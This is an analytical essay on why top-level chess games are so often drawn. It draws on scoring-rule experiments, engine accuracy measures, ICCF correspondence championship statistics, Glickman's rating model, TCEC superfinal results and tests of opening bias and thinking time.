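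The best choice of opening depends on how much a win is worth. A player leading late in a match will prefer a safe opening, while a player who is behind needs a sharp one. Only the winner of the Candidates Tournament becomes the challenger, so finishing second by avoiding risks achieves little. Qi found that players rated at least 2700 drew substantially less often than usual in a sample of games from March 2026, and attributes this partly to the 2026 Candidates Tournament and to some of its players' preparation games. This is suggestive, but the sample covers a single month and combines the Candidates with other events. Qi adds that younger players usually draw less.

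Organisers have tried to discourage caution by banning early draw agreements. FIDE prohibited agreed draws in fewer than 30 moves in 1962, but players got around the rule by deliberately repeating positions, and FIDE dropped it two years later. World championship rules have prohibited agreed draws before move 40 since 2021. Even when such bans prevent early draws, players can still avoid taking risks.

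Other organisers have changed the scoring, and some tournaments give three points for a win and one for a draw. Under this system, the sharp opening in the example above averages 1.30 points per game and the safe one 1.05. Kaufman objects that most draws at the top happen because White's advantage is too small to win, and that the system penalises Black for drawing, which is a good result for Black. Players could also arrange to trade wins, which would earn each of them more points than two draws would.

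The 2026 Sinquefield Cup in St Louis kept the normal scoring but paid a bonus for wins. According to FIDE's *Wesley So claims his third Sinquefield Cup title*, the organisers added a bonus pool of $125,000, split equally among all the wins, to the base prize fund of $350,000. The ten players met once each, for a total of 45 games. If 15 of these had been decisive, each win would have earned about $8,300. If only five had been, each would have earned $25,000, so the reward for taking risks grows as draws become more common. The leaders, Wesley So and Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu, still drew their game in the final round and went to a tie-break.

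### Changing what counts as a draw

Kaufman and the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel have proposed scoring some draws unequally. Kaufman tested the idea with Komodo, at a level of play meant to match a human world championship. Under normal rules, 65.6 percent of the games were draws. Giving three-quarters of a point to a player who stalemates the opponent (leaves them with no legal move, though not in check) reduced this to 63.4 percent. Doing the same for a player who captures everything except the opponent's king reduced it to 55.9 percent. When Kaufman also gave only a quarter point to a player who repeated the position for the third time, the rate dropped to 22.6 percent.

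The last change had by far the largest effect because, in Kaufman's experiments, most repetitions occurred where any other move would have led to a less clearly drawn position. One side repeated moves to secure a half-point instead of playing on with an uncertain result. The draw rate fell by about two-thirds in these tests, even though the players' strength did not change. A high draw rate can thus depend heavily on how the rules reward repetition.

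Qi has proposed a one-sided rule, under which White loses if White is responsible for a threefold repetition, but Black can still draw by repeating. The rule is meant to remove White's safest way of drawing and to offset the advantage of moving first. Qi's simulations suggest that penalising both sides would increase White's advantage, because Black relies more on repetition as a defence.

To test the proposal, Qi had Stockfish play itself from 100 common openings, with several combinations of playing strength and how readily it accepted draws. In one set of games, Qi used the normal rules and then rescored White's repetitions as losses. In another, White played under the new rule and avoided repetitions. The rule consistently lowered the draw rate. In some settings, both sides won more often, since White had to look for an active alternative to repeating. Qi expects the effect on humans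 to be larger because of the added pressure, but nobody has tested the rule in serious human games.

### The accuracy of championship games

Engines can measure the quality of play more directly than results can. The usual measure is average centipawn loss. For each move, an engine compares its evaluation after the move played with its evaluation after the best move it finds. The difference, in centipawns, is the player's loss on that move. The player's score for the game is the average loss over all their moves, so lower scores are better. Some estimates of a perfect player's rating start from such measurements.

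*Exact, Exacting*, by cynosureChess, describes how Lichess used Stockfish 14 to analyse every championship game from 1886 to early in the 2021 match. In some of the earliest games, the two players' average losses per move totalled more than 200 centipawns. Accuracy improved quickly in the time of Lasker and Capablanca, reaching a level comparable with that of later pre-computer champions. It improved again from about 2007, when engines became central to preparation. The most accurate game was the third of the 2021 match, in which Carlsen lost an average of 2 centipawns per move and Ian Nepomniachtchi 3.

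These measurements support the view that modern champions make fewer mistakes than those of 1886. They give less support to the idea that accuracy alone determines the draw rate, because championship play has become considerably more accurate since the 1920s without a clear increase in draws. This may be because today's players are better at creating problems for each other as well as solving them, but match formats and the small number of games make it hard to tell.

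Another problem with the accuracy scores is that players can improve them by avoiding complications, which lowers their average loss without making them any better at handling complications. According to cynosureChess, the most accurate games were mostly short ones in which the players followed well-known openings, exchanged pieces quickly and reached endings where many moves were equally good. The five most accurate included games by Bobby Fischer, Karpov and Kasparov, all from before the computer era.

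Another problem is that the engine used to evaluate the moves may resemble the one the players prepared with. A player who has memorised Stockfish's recommendations will score well when Stockfish evaluates the moves. Players also often prepare with stronger hardware and deeper searches than Lichess used, so a move that looks like a mistake at a depth of 20 half-moves may prove good at a depth of 45.

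A low average loss can also hide a decisive mistake. A player who loses 80 centipawns on one move and none on 39 others averages a loss of 2, the same as Carlsen in the record game, but that one mistake can be enough to lose. Kaufman estimates from engine games that, with the best play now available, an opening advantage of more than about 70 centipawns is more likely to lead to a win than a draw.

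The 2021 match shows that a few accurate games do little to predict the ones that follow. When Lichess analysed the match after three games, all drawn, it was on course to be the most accurate yet. Carlsen then won four of the remaining eight games, several after simple blunders by Nepomniachtchi.

Looking for missed chances gives a better picture of how a game came to be drawn. *The World Championship Match in 5 Graphs*, by the Lichess blogger jk_182, counts the games in the 2024 match in which the engine evaluation put one player more than a pawn ahead. Gukesh had such an advantage in six games and won three of them. Ding Liren won all but one of the games in which he had such an advantage. Up to four of the nine draws may therefore have included a large advantage that a player failed to convert. An advantage of that size is not always a theoretical win, so some of these draws may not contain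 an error that changed the result.

The tenth game of the 2026 match followed the same pattern. According to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026), Sindarov's questionable 16th move allowed Gukesh a strong sacrifice. Sindarov was briefly much worse on move 25, but Gukesh missed the best continuation and later stood slightly worse himself before the game ended in a draw.

### What "100% accuracy" means

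In *100% accuracy for Ding Liren and Gukesh in their 4th game draw*, FIDE reported that both players had an accuracy of 100 percent in the fourth game of their 2024 match, and added that such a game can only end in a draw. That would follow if the starting position is a draw and the accuracy score detects every error that changes the result, but neither assumption has been proven.

An accuracy percentage usually converts the losses an engine finds in a player's moves into a score out of 100. A perfect score means the engine found no loss large enough to count, given its settings and the formula. FIDE named neither the engine nor the formula, so nobody can repeat the measurement exactly. A deeper search might find a mistake in the same game, and another formula might give a lower score for the same moves.

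Still, the game was not very difficult, so it may well have contained no errors that changed the result. Ding chose a rare opening to avoid Gukesh's preparation, but got only a very small advantage. The Indian grandmaster Vidit Gujrathi, who had once faced the same position, said that it was not really dangerous for Black and that the play was quite easy. The players soon reached an ending with queens and rooks and repeated the position on move 42. In an ending where most reasonable moves keep the draw, two players can avoid every losing move without playing close to perfectly in general.

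A perfect accuracy score doesn't show that the players made the most of their chances. Around move 16, engines found ways for Ding to keep fighting for the initiative, but he could not see clearly where they led, so he simplified the position. If both choices kept the game level, simplifying did not reduce his accuracy. A player trying to score as well as possible against Gukesh might have chosen the more complicated continuation, because Gukesh was more likely to go wrong in it. Ding also went wrong in harder positions later in the match. He lost the eleventh and fourteenth games through blunders, and the fourteenth decided the title.

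## Draws in correspondence chess played with engines

Correspondence players have days to choose each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, lets them consult engines and databases. In the final that began in 2015, each player had 50 days for every ten moves and up to 45 days of leave a year, according to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*. Each finalist plays all the others at once, one game against each, so a player in a field of 17 has 16 games. A final usually takes two to five years.

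Correspondence chess allows an enormous amount of computing per move. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), the winner of the 32nd final describes using two servers that could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. If they ran day and night, with an average of five days per move split among 16 games, they could examine about 2.7 trillion positions for each move. The human player chooses the openings, decides which lines the engines should examine further, and has the final say on every move. Once only seven pieces remain, ICCF (2026) allows players to claim the exact result given by a tablebase.

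Correspondence games played with engines are some of the best available evidence on near-perfect play. An engine that searches for days avoids many mistakes it would make in a few minutes, and the human can look for mistakes it still misses. Championship games also begin from the normal starting position, so biased openings do not affect the draw rate.

### Draw rates in the world championship finals

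In the first World Correspondence Chess Championship final, played from 1950 to 1953, 22 of the 85 recorded games were draws, or 26 percent. The draw rate first exceeded 50 percent in the 16th final, which began in 1999, and reached 75 percent in the 25th. The counts below come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, except those for the 33rd final, which come from Tani (2025), *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

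| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 2009–13 | 120 | 90 | 75.0% |
| 26th | 2010–15 | 136 | 112 | 82.4% |
| 27th | 2011–14 | 136 | 120 | 88.2% |
| 28th | 2013–17 | 136 | 116 | 85.3% |
| 29th | 2015–18 | 136 | 123 | 90.4% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 2019–22 | 136 | 121 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 92.6% |

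The draw rate seems to level off at around 90 percent after the 29th final, but in each of the last two finals one player accounts for most or all of the decisive games. In the 32nd final, Steffen Bock of Germany lost 13 of his 16 games and drew the other three. The other 16 players drew 116 of their 120 games against one another, or 97 percent.

The former champion Aleksandr Dronov died in December 2023 with ten of his games in the 33rd final unfinished, and his opponents received wins in all ten. The other 16 players drew all 120 of their games against one another, so the ten who had been awarded wins shared the title, half a point ahead of the six who had already drawn with Dronov. Under the rules in force since January 2026, adjudicators would decide most such unfinished games.

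The 34th final began in December 2024 with only 15 players, because Tani could not find 17 who were qualified and willing to play. By late August 2026, 54 percent of its games (about 57 of 105) had finished, all of them draws, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026).

### How players still lose

Some decisive games in earlier finals were ordinary defeats. In the 31st final, Ron Langeveld beat Stanislav Marek in 40 moves, according to ICCF's published game record, and was a bishop ahead at the end. The 13 decisive games of the 29th final also look like ordinary defeats, because seven players shared the losses, no player lost more than three, and the official table marks no game as a forfeit.

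Bock's losses in the 32nd final look different. A contributor to the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* checked a couple of them with Stockfish, found the final positions even, and suspected special circumstances. Players sometimes abandon their games. In a thread started by Uski (2023), *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Harvey Williamson describes a European championship final in which one player ran out of time in most games, giving many opponents a win. Two or so games are too few to establish why Bock lost all thirteen.

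Four players tied for first place in the 32nd final, each having beaten Bock and one other player. Edwards won the title on tie-break, 68.25 to 68, because his other win was against Miroslav Michalek, who finished half a point above the other players his rivals beat. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), Edwards says that one of his two wins came from a clerical error, but he doesn't name the opponent. If that opponent was Michalek, chess mistakes decided at most three of the 120 games that didn't involve Bock.

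### Why Elo ratings failed

The rise in draws made ICCF's rating system less accurate. The Elo formula gives the same expected score for a 100-point gap at every level, but among strong correspondence players the favourite was winning far less often than predicted. Gray (2021), in *Congress proposal 2021-031 Alteration to Appendix 1*, examined games from 2015 to 2018 that involved at least one player rated above 2450. In 1,585 games with a gap of about 100 points, the formula predicted that the favourites would have 282 more wins than losses, but they had only 94 more. ICCF was already using a flatter version of the formula, with 640 in place of the usual 400, so the standard version would have been even less accurate.

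Higher-rated players therefore lost rating points even when they played as well as could be expected. With a K-factor of 10, a draw against someone rated 100 points lower reduced a player's rating by about 0.9 points, and most games were draws. The number of players rated above 2600 fell from 80 in 2005 to 20 in 2019, while the engines players used became much stronger.

Gray proposed flattening the formula further for players above 2400. ICCF instead asked Mark Glickman, a statistician at Harvard, to design a new system, which it has used since 2023. In *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, Glickman (2025) examined about 150,000 games between players with similar ratings. The odds of a draw rose steadily with the players' average rating and levelled off slightly at the top. In a separate set of 17,414 games, 87 percent were draws when White was in the strongest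 third of players, compared with 78 percent for the middle third and 47 percent for the weakest.

Glickman's model gives each player a strength θ, where zero corresponds to a rating of 1500 and each additional unit to about 174 points. ICCF chose to ignore the advantage of playing White, so for players i and j the three possible results have these weights:

- i wins: e^(θi)
- j wins: e^(θj)
- draw: e^(β0 + (1 + β1)(θi + θj)/2)

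The probability of each result is its weight divided by the sum of all three. For two players of equal strength θ, this simplifies to

P(draw) = e^(β0 + β1θ) / (2 + e^(β0 + β1θ))

β0 sets the draw rate between two players rated 1500, and β1 sets how quickly the draw rate between equally rated players changes with their rating. Glickman chose 0.353 for β0 and 0.570 for β1, the values that best predicted later results from earlier ones. They give a draw rate of 41.6 percent between two players rated 1500 and 95 percent between two players rated 2500.

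A 100-point rating lead therefore raises the expected score less among stronger players. The fitted model gives the favourite an expected score of 58 percent when the players are rated 1550 and 1450, but 51 percent when they are rated 2500 and 2400. The standard Elo formula gives 64 percent in both cases. Under the fitted model, a strong player who draws with a slightly weaker one would lose almost no rating points.

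ICCF did not adopt these values because they would have made ratings swing too much and put many strong players above 3000, which officials thought members would not accept. The values also produced very small rating changes for draws between top players. The version in use assumes draw rates of 60 percent at 1500 and 80 percent at 2500. The second figure is well below the roughly 95 percent that Glickman reports for top players, so ICCF's ratings are a poor guide to how often the best players draw. However, this version predicts that a player near the top will score about 53 percent against an opponent rated 100 points lower, which matches Gray's count.

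Since stronger players draw more, Glickman's model treats a draw as evidence of strength. Two equal players who drew would therefore both have gained points. Glickman corrected this, and the version in use leaves their ratings unchanged.

### What the human player adds

Edwards argues that leaving the moves to an engine is not enough. His main example is a game he won in 2017 against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, Edwards moved a bishop to d3, which seemed to lose a knight. Engines rejected the move even after days of analysis because they searched less closely once the knight was trapped. Four moves later, White could sacrifice a bishop on h7 and win by force. When Edwards entered the moves up to the sacrifice and restarted the analysis, the engines confirmed that White was winning.

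Lobanov had often played this variation without his computer finding the problem. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, reached the same position soon afterwards and chose a different move. If Edwards's analysis is right, Black's position was already lost before move 12, and earlier opponents had missed the win.

Edwards recommends choosing openings with fixed pawn structures, where plans can take dozens of moves, and avoiding forced sequences that let the opponent's computer calculate a draw. He also advises making engines re-examine moves they have rejected, and using judgement when several moves have nearly equal evaluations. In the 32nd final, he drew comfortably with Black in several games because his opponents chose sharp lines in which his computer could find a clear path to equality.

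Edwards's game against Sergey Osipov in the same final shows how hard it has become to win this way. He planned to make Black advance a pawn to b3 and then attack on the other side of the board. Getting the pawn as far as b5 took 37 moves. He thought he could force it to b4, but only after more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed Black to claim a draw. He tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

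The win against Lobanov is Edwards's best evidence for human insight, but it came before Stockfish began using a neural network in 2020, so it involved engines much weaker than today's. Edwards writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that the new engines changed everything, and that slow manoeuvring in fixed positions may be the main hope left for humans.

### Few errors or shared blind spots?

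The simplest explanation for the draws is that the leading players almost never make an error that changes the result. The 120 straight draws in the 33rd final fit this well, but they do not rule out a small rate of decisive games. If each game had a 2.5 percent chance of being decisive, 120 straight draws would still occur about one time in 20.

The players also had good reason to look for each other's mistakes, because one more win would have given a player sole possession of the 33rd title. Each player had years to find that win and could choose openings designed to be difficult for their opponents' engines.

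But not every game was a serious test. In the 33rd final, Javier Ros Padilla and Angel Acevedo Villalba repeated moves and agreed to a draw on move 15, and both finished among the ten champions. Such a game gives little evidence of how they would have handled a difficult position.

The other explanation is that the players consult similar engines and so miss the same errors. Jouni Uski joked in the thread about the 33rd final that 17 versions of Stockfish were playing. Uri Blass replied that the players probably didn't always play Stockfish's top choice, but he believed they all checked their moves with it. If so, they may share its blind spots, much as Lobanov and his earlier opponents seem to have shared one. Edwards ran his old games through neural-network engines and found serious errors in almost every game. Some of those games probably date from before strong engines, so this does not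 show how many errors players make with engine help.

Results from unbalanced positions are some evidence against shared blindness. In 2025, ICCF started an event for players rated around 2500 with biased openings like those in engine tournaments. While it was under way, Williamson, a participant, predicted in a thread started by Uski (2025), *ICCF tries to value draws*, that 99 percent of the games would not be draws. If the prediction proves roughly right, these players can win when the opening gives them a large enough advantage, so they would probably also punish most large errors in normal games.

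Computing power may still matter. Edwards blames the Russian team's poor result in a correspondence Olympiad mainly on sanctions that kept its players from getting powerful hardware. If so, players with weaker computers make errors that others can exploit. However, three of the ten players who shared the 33rd title were Russian, and none of the three lost a game.

The championship results are strong evidence that the best correspondence players rarely make errors that an opponent with similar tools can punish. They are much weaker evidence that the players make no errors, so they do not show how close the players are to perfect play. Analysing the drawn games of the 2010s with today's engines and counting the wins that both players missed would help. Many missed wins would suggest that current draws also contain undetected errors, while very few would favour the explanation that the players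 make few or no errors.

A new tie-break could provide evidence on how similar players' choices are. ICCF now lets organisers of individual tournaments award tie-break points for predicting the opponent's moves. Over a set range of moves, each player submits a planned reply to an expected move and earns a point if the opponent plays the expected move. Frequent correct predictions would show that players often agree on the best move. They could agree because only one move is good or because they use the same engine, so positions with several roughly equal moves would be the most informative.

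## Engine tournaments and experiments with openings and thinking time

Engines spend far less time on each move than correspondence players, but they play many more games. A tester can also repeat a match after changing only the openings or the time limit. In one such experiment, the same two engines drew 94 percent of their games from one set of openings and 33 percent from another. Interpreting a draw rate in engine chess therefore requires knowing the starting positions.

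### The Top Chess Engine Championship superfinals

Each TCEC season ends with a superfinal between the two engines that did best in the earlier stages. The superfinal has had 100 games since season 8.

| Season | Ended | Winner and runner-up | Wins | Draws | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2011 | Houdini, Rybka | 12–5 | 23 | 58% |
| 4 | 2013 | Houdini, Stockfish | 6–4 | 38 | 79% |
| 8 | 2015 | Komodo, Stockfish | 9–2 | 89 | 89% |
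| 14 | 2019 | Stockfish, Leela | 10–9 | 81 | 81% |
| 22 | 2022 | Stockfish, KomodoDragon | 28–9 | 63 | 63% |
| 25 | 2023 | Stockfish, Leela | 27–23 | 50 | 50% |
| 26 | 2024 | Stockfish, Leela | 31–17 | 52 | 52% |
| 27 | 2025 | Stockfish, Leela | 35–18 | 47 | 47% |
| 28 | 2025 | Stockfish, Leela | 36–21 | 43 | 43% |
| 29 | 2026 | Stockfish, Reckless | 41–23 | 36 | 36% |

Season 29 is the latest TCEC season with a finished superfinal. According to Chessdom, the website that organises TCEC, its superfinal was the first in many seasons without Leela, which lost its place to a newcomer called Reckless.

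The engines have kept improving, so the draw rate does not measure how well they play. If it did, they would have improved until 2015 and become much worse since. Chessdom, in its observations on season 28, describes each season's Stockfish as "palpably stronger" than the last. That season also used far more powerful hardware than before, which should have produced more draws.

Much of the fall in the draw rate is due to the choice of openings, since more biased openings lead to fewer draws. *Season 25 superfinal statistics* (2023), on the blog My TCEC Experience, reports that Jeroen Noomen chose the openings and that the engines had almost no freedom to vary them.

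TCEC also runs a shorter knockout Cup, and its draw rates vary widely even when the finalists are the same. In finals between Stockfish and Leela, 9 of 28 games were drawn in July 2023, 17 of 22 in March 2024, and 13 of 36 in October 2024. These samples are small. TCEC changes its openings at every stage, which is a more likely cause of the variation than changes in the engines' strength, because the two engines can hardly have become much better and then much worse in 15 months.

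Game pairs help separate the effect of the openings from that of the engines, since pairs in which each engine wins once mostly reflect the opening. The blog's summaries of seasons 27 and 28 are detailed enough to sort all fifty pairs in each final by result, and the same can be done for seasons 19 and 25.

| Season | Each engine won once | One engine won the pair | Both games drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
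| 19 | 8 | 11 | 31 |
| 25 | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| 27 | 14 | 25 | 11 |
| 28 | 16 | 24 | 10 |

Between seasons 19 and 25, the draw rate fell from 73 to 50 percent, mainly because more openings gave each engine a win. It changed little between seasons 25 and 27, even though Stockfish took a much larger lead, winning 21 pairs instead of 9.

Game pairs also provide evidence about errors, however biased the opening is. An error-free player never loses a pair. If the opening is a win for White, the error-free player wins its game as White and scores at least one point out of two. If the opening is a draw, it scores at least half a point in each game, so again at least one point in total. An engine that loses a pair must therefore have made a result-changing error or lost on time.

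By this test, Leela made such errors in at least 21 of the 50 pairs in season 27, and Stockfish in at least 4. Stockfish lost another 5 pairs in season 28. The games were slow, with a median length of nearly four and a half hours according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). But the openings put the engines close to the border between a win and a draw, where a small mistake can change the result. The same engines would probably make fewer such errors from the normal starting position.

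The true number of errors may also be higher, because the organisers stop a game and record a draw when both engines have judged it nearly level for several moves. If both engines are wrong, the game ends before anyone can discover the mistake. The rule ended 44 percent of all games in season 27, and 47 percent of all games that season were draws.

Game 94 of that season shows that a leading engine can badly misjudge an ending. Stockfish found a forced win on move 64, with eight pieces left on the board, while Leela still evaluated the position as close to level and began to change its evaluation only on move 71. If Stockfish had made the same mistake, the game might have been recorded as an ordinary draw.

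### One pair of engines with different openings

Stefan Pohl, the German tester whose rating list appeared earlier, has measured the effect of openings much more directly. For *Anti Draw Openings*, he had Stockfish 15 play KomodoDragon 3.1, a successor to Komodo, in a long series of 1,000-game matches. Each engine had three minutes per game plus one second per move, on a single processor thread. He used 500 openings from each set, and the engines played each one twice, with colours reversed.

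The biased openings in the table are from Pohl's "Unbalanced Human Openings". They are the first six or eight moves of games between reasonably strong human players. Pohl kept the positions in which KomodoDragon evaluated White as ahead by a chosen amount, given here in pawns.

| Openings | Stockfish's wins and losses | Draw rate | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balsa (ordinary) | 53–5 | 94.2% | 16 |
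| Hert 500 (ordinary) | 94–11 | 89.5% | 30 |
| Stockfish 8-move set (ordinary) | 99–19 | 88.2% | 28 |
| Feobos (ordinary) | 146–27 | 82.7% | 42 |
| Biased, 6 moves, +1.10 to +1.19 | 351–84 | 56.5% | 96 |
| Biased, 8 moves, +1.10 to +1.19 | 352–95 | 55.3% | 92 |
| Biased, 8 moves, +1.20 to +1.29 | 384–120 | 49.6% | 94 |
| Biased, 8 moves, +1.30 to +1.39 | 412–180 | 40.8% | 82 |

The four ordinary opening sets averaged 88.7 percent draws and a 30-point lead for Stockfish. With moderately biased openings, the draw rate fell to about 55 percent and the lead rose above 90 points. The engines, hardware and time limit were the same throughout, so Stockfish's lead ranged from 16 to 96 points depending on the openings.

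Even the ordinary opening sets differ a good deal. Against Stockfish, KomodoDragon lost five times as many games as it won from the Feobos openings, and more than ten times as many from the Balsa openings. Yet the rating gap was much smaller with Balsa, because so few games were decisive that Stockfish could gain little from winning nearly all of those.

A later test in *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* gave similar results. Pohl had Stockfish 16 play Torch 1, another leading engine, at the same time limit. Two balanced sets produced about 91 percent draws and gaps of 15 and 24 points, while the new biased sets produced 33 to 57 percent draws and gaps of 67 to 92 points.

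Pohl advises testers to keep the draw rate between about 45 and 60 percent, and supplies opening sets with increasing bias to help them do so. Each step up lowers the draw rate by about five percentage points. As engines and hardware improve and draws become more common, testers can move to a more biased set. Testers who follow this advice will report roughly the same draw rate every year, however much the engines improve.

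### Why a very large bias stops helping

A simple model shows why the gap grows with the bias and then shrinks again. Suppose a side wins if it finishes more than one pawn ahead, and the game is otherwise a draw. During a game, the stronger engine gains an average of 0.1 pawns on its opponent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 pawns. The engines play each opening with both colours.

| White's advantage after the opening | Draw rate | Stronger engine's score | Rating gap |
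|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 50.5% | 3 |
| One pawn | 50% | 54.9% | 34 |
| Two pawns | 1% | 50.2% | 2 |

Gaining a tenth of a pawn almost never turns a draw into a win from a level opening. It often changes the result when the opening is worth one pawn to White, because the game then starts on the border between a draw and a win. If the opening is worth two pawns, White nearly always wins, whichever engine has White, so when the engines play it once with each color, they usually win one game each.

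Pohl gives the same explanation for the limit on useful bias. When the bias of the eight-move sets in the first test rose from about +1.15 to +1.35, Stockfish won 60 more games but lost 85 more. The gap fell from 92 to 82 points, although a difference of that size between two 1,000-game matches could be chance. The 2024 test, with larger matches of 3,000 games each, suggests a slower decline, from 80 points to 75 as the draw rate fell from 55 to 35 percent.

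The model also shows that a moderate draw rate does not guarantee a useful set of openings. If half the openings were level and the other half gave a two-pawn advantage, about half the games would be draws, but the gap would be only about 2 points. A similar mix may explain Pohl's results with openings in which Black cannot castle kingside. They produced 45 percent draws and a gap of no more than 68 points, compared with 98 points for a set of human openings with almost the same draw rate. Pohl had not sorted the no-castling openings by the size of White's advantage, so many of them were probably too easy to win or to draw.

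The border between a win and a draw seems to lie near one pawn for current engines. The Stockfish team scales its evaluations so that an advantage of 100 centipawns means a 50 percent chance of beating an equal opponent. In 60,000 game pairs from Pohl's rating list, each engine won once in 19.4 percent of pairs, and both games were draws in 19.5 percent. We would expect these two figures to be nearly equal for openings close to the border.

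These numbers depend on which engine evaluates the positions. KomodoDragon 3.3 rates the same positions about a quarter of a pawn lower than version 2.6, so Pohl's 2024 sets start at +0.85 instead of +1.10, with roughly the same bias. The one-pawn border likewise reflects the convention of Stockfish's scale as much as chess itself.

### More time per move

Longer thinking time makes draws more common when the openings stay the same. The clearest example is AlphaZero's play against itself, which Tomašev and colleagues published in 2020. Draws made up 88.2 percent of about 10,000 games at one second per move and 97.9 percent of 1,000 games at one minute per move.

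Randomness in the early moves may have caused some of the remaining 21 decisive games. White won 18 of the 21, so Black's errors, or the random moves Black was given, decided most of them.

The researchers also found that extra thinking time led to more draws under each of nine altered sets of rules. Torpedo, the variant with the fewest draws, lets pawns advance two squares from anywhere on the board. Its draw rate rose from 72 percent at one second to 89 percent at one minute.

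The choice of opening also affected AlphaZero's draw rate. When the researchers made it begin with the Dutch Defence, a slightly inferior choice for Black, draws fell from 88 to 74 percent of its one-second games.

Because both sides had the extra minute, these experiments cannot show how much stronger it made AlphaZero. For that, only one side should get more computation. Andreas Strangmueller, another tester, did this with two copies of Stockfish 13, one using 32 processor threads and the other 16. They played with one minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, and Pohl reports the results of three 1,000-game matches:

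| Openings | Wins and losses with 32 threads | Draw rate | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 4 moves | 67–10 | 92.3% | 20 |
| Kings in opposite corners, balanced | 125–14 | 86.1% | 39 |
| Kings in opposite corners, biased | 333–150 | 51.7% | 64 |

The extra threads clearly helped, since the 32-thread copy won 67 of the 77 decisive games even from ordinary openings. Doubling the threads added 20, 39 or 64 Elo points, depending on the openings. When Pohl rescored the last match by a method that allows no draws, the gap rose to 131 points. Estimates of the Elo gain from doubling computation should therefore be reported with both the openings and the scoring method.

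If the openings in the ordinary games were draws with perfect play, the 16-thread copy made a losing error in at least 6.7 percent of those games. It had only about a minute for each game and predated several major improvements, so today's engines should do much better at longer time limits.

### Draws between weakened engines

Another way to test how draws depend on strength is to weaken an engine. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (Flick, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) used a setting in Stockfish 15.1 that makes the engine consider several moves at shallow depth and sometimes choose a worse one. The study tried three levels, with nominal ratings of 1320, 2000 and 2500, and gave both sides the same level and a hundredth of a second per move.

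In 17,400 games, the draw rate rose from 1.1 percent at the lowest level to 12.8 percent at the middle one and 16.2 percent at the highest, similar to the pattern in human chess. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,800 games, the rates were 18.8, 12.7 and 24.2 percent. The weakest engine drew more often than the middle one, by more than chance would easily explain.

The repeat used the same version of Stockfish and the same settings, but a different computer and a newly written program to run the games. The researchers cannot tell which of these caused the change, though the way the games ended offers some clues. Of the 113 draws at the lowest level, 35 came from a rule that stopped games after 150 moves by each side, and 22 from the same position occurring five times. The program sent Stockfish only the current position, without the earlier moves, so the engine could not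 detect repeated positions.

The levels' results did not fit a single rating scale either. The middle level won all 200 games against the lowest, and the highest scored 93.8 percent against the middle. On such a scale, the highest should have beaten the lowest almost every time, but it scored only 93.9 percent and lost 18 of 400 games. The lost games were long, and Flick and colleagues suggest that the random choice of worse moves may do more harm in longer games.

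An engine that makes random mistakes on purpose is a poor model of a top engine, so these results don't contradict the link between strength and draws at the highest level. They show that a draw rate can depend on the hardware, the program that runs the games and the rule for stopping them, even when the engine and its settings are the same. This makes it risky to compare draw rates from different experiments.

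### The gains claimed for new versions of Stockfish

The Stockfish team reports that version 17 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 16 and won up to 4.5 times as many game pairs as it lost. It reports the same gain for version 18 over version 17, with four times as many pairs won as lost. Version 19 gained up to 44 points. On Pohl's list for November 2026, a test version from 25 October is rated 9 points above Stockfish 19.

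These gains show no sign of shrinking, whereas Regan assumed, in arguing for a nearby ceiling, that each improvement would be smaller than the one before. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026) dates version 18 to 31 January 2026, so version 19 gained its 44 points in just over seven months. We need to know which openings the developers used before treating this as evidence against Regan's argument.

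The announcements do not name the openings, but other evidence strongly suggests they were biased. Stockfish's developers test changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. Pohl says Fishtest uses one large biased set, and found that it produced 47 percent draws between Stockfish 16 and Torch. *Useful data*, a copy of a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, also names one of Pohl's biased sets in its account of a test with tablebases.

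Damas Clásicas (2025), in *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, quotes the results of a 4,902-game test of a late-2025 version of Stockfish against Stockfish 17. The engines used eight threads and had one minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move. The new version won 1,605 games, lost 1,012 and drew 2,285, which is a draw rate of 47 percent and a gain of 42 Elo points.

Of the 2,451 game pairs, the new version won 773, lost 183 and tied 1,495. It won three pairs by 2–0, and every other pair with a winner contained exactly one draw, which accounts for 953 draws. The remaining 1,332 draws came from 666 tied pairs in which both games were drawn. In the other 829 tied pairs, each engine won once. Engines this strong would be unlikely to trade wins in a third of all pairs unless the openings strongly favoured one side.

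If each pair counted as a single game, the new version would score 62 percent and lead by about 85 points, twice its lead when games are counted individually.

More computing power seems to reduce the gain slightly, even from biased openings. Damas Clásicas also reports two much larger tests, in which the new version gained 45 points with one processor core and 40 with eight, each with a margin of error of 1.3 points. The previous round of tests showed a similar difference, with gains of 32 and 29 points.

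### Improvement as saved time

The Stockfish team also describes progress in terms of thinking time. It says that upgrading from version 14 to version 17 lets users analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality.

Measuring progress by the extra time an older version needs to match a newer one has an advantage over ratings, because draws can hide a difference in strength without changing the time needed to make up for it. If version 14 with an hour plays as well as version 17 with ten minutes, a match between them on those terms should end about level from any set of openings.

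Time savings are still a poor guide to the distance from perfect play, because they can continue long after results have almost stopped changing. Suppose an engine already found a move that keeps the draw in almost every position it met. A new version that found the same moves in a sixth of the time would be a large technical advance, but it would win hardly any more games at long time limits.

### What the gains are worth from level positions

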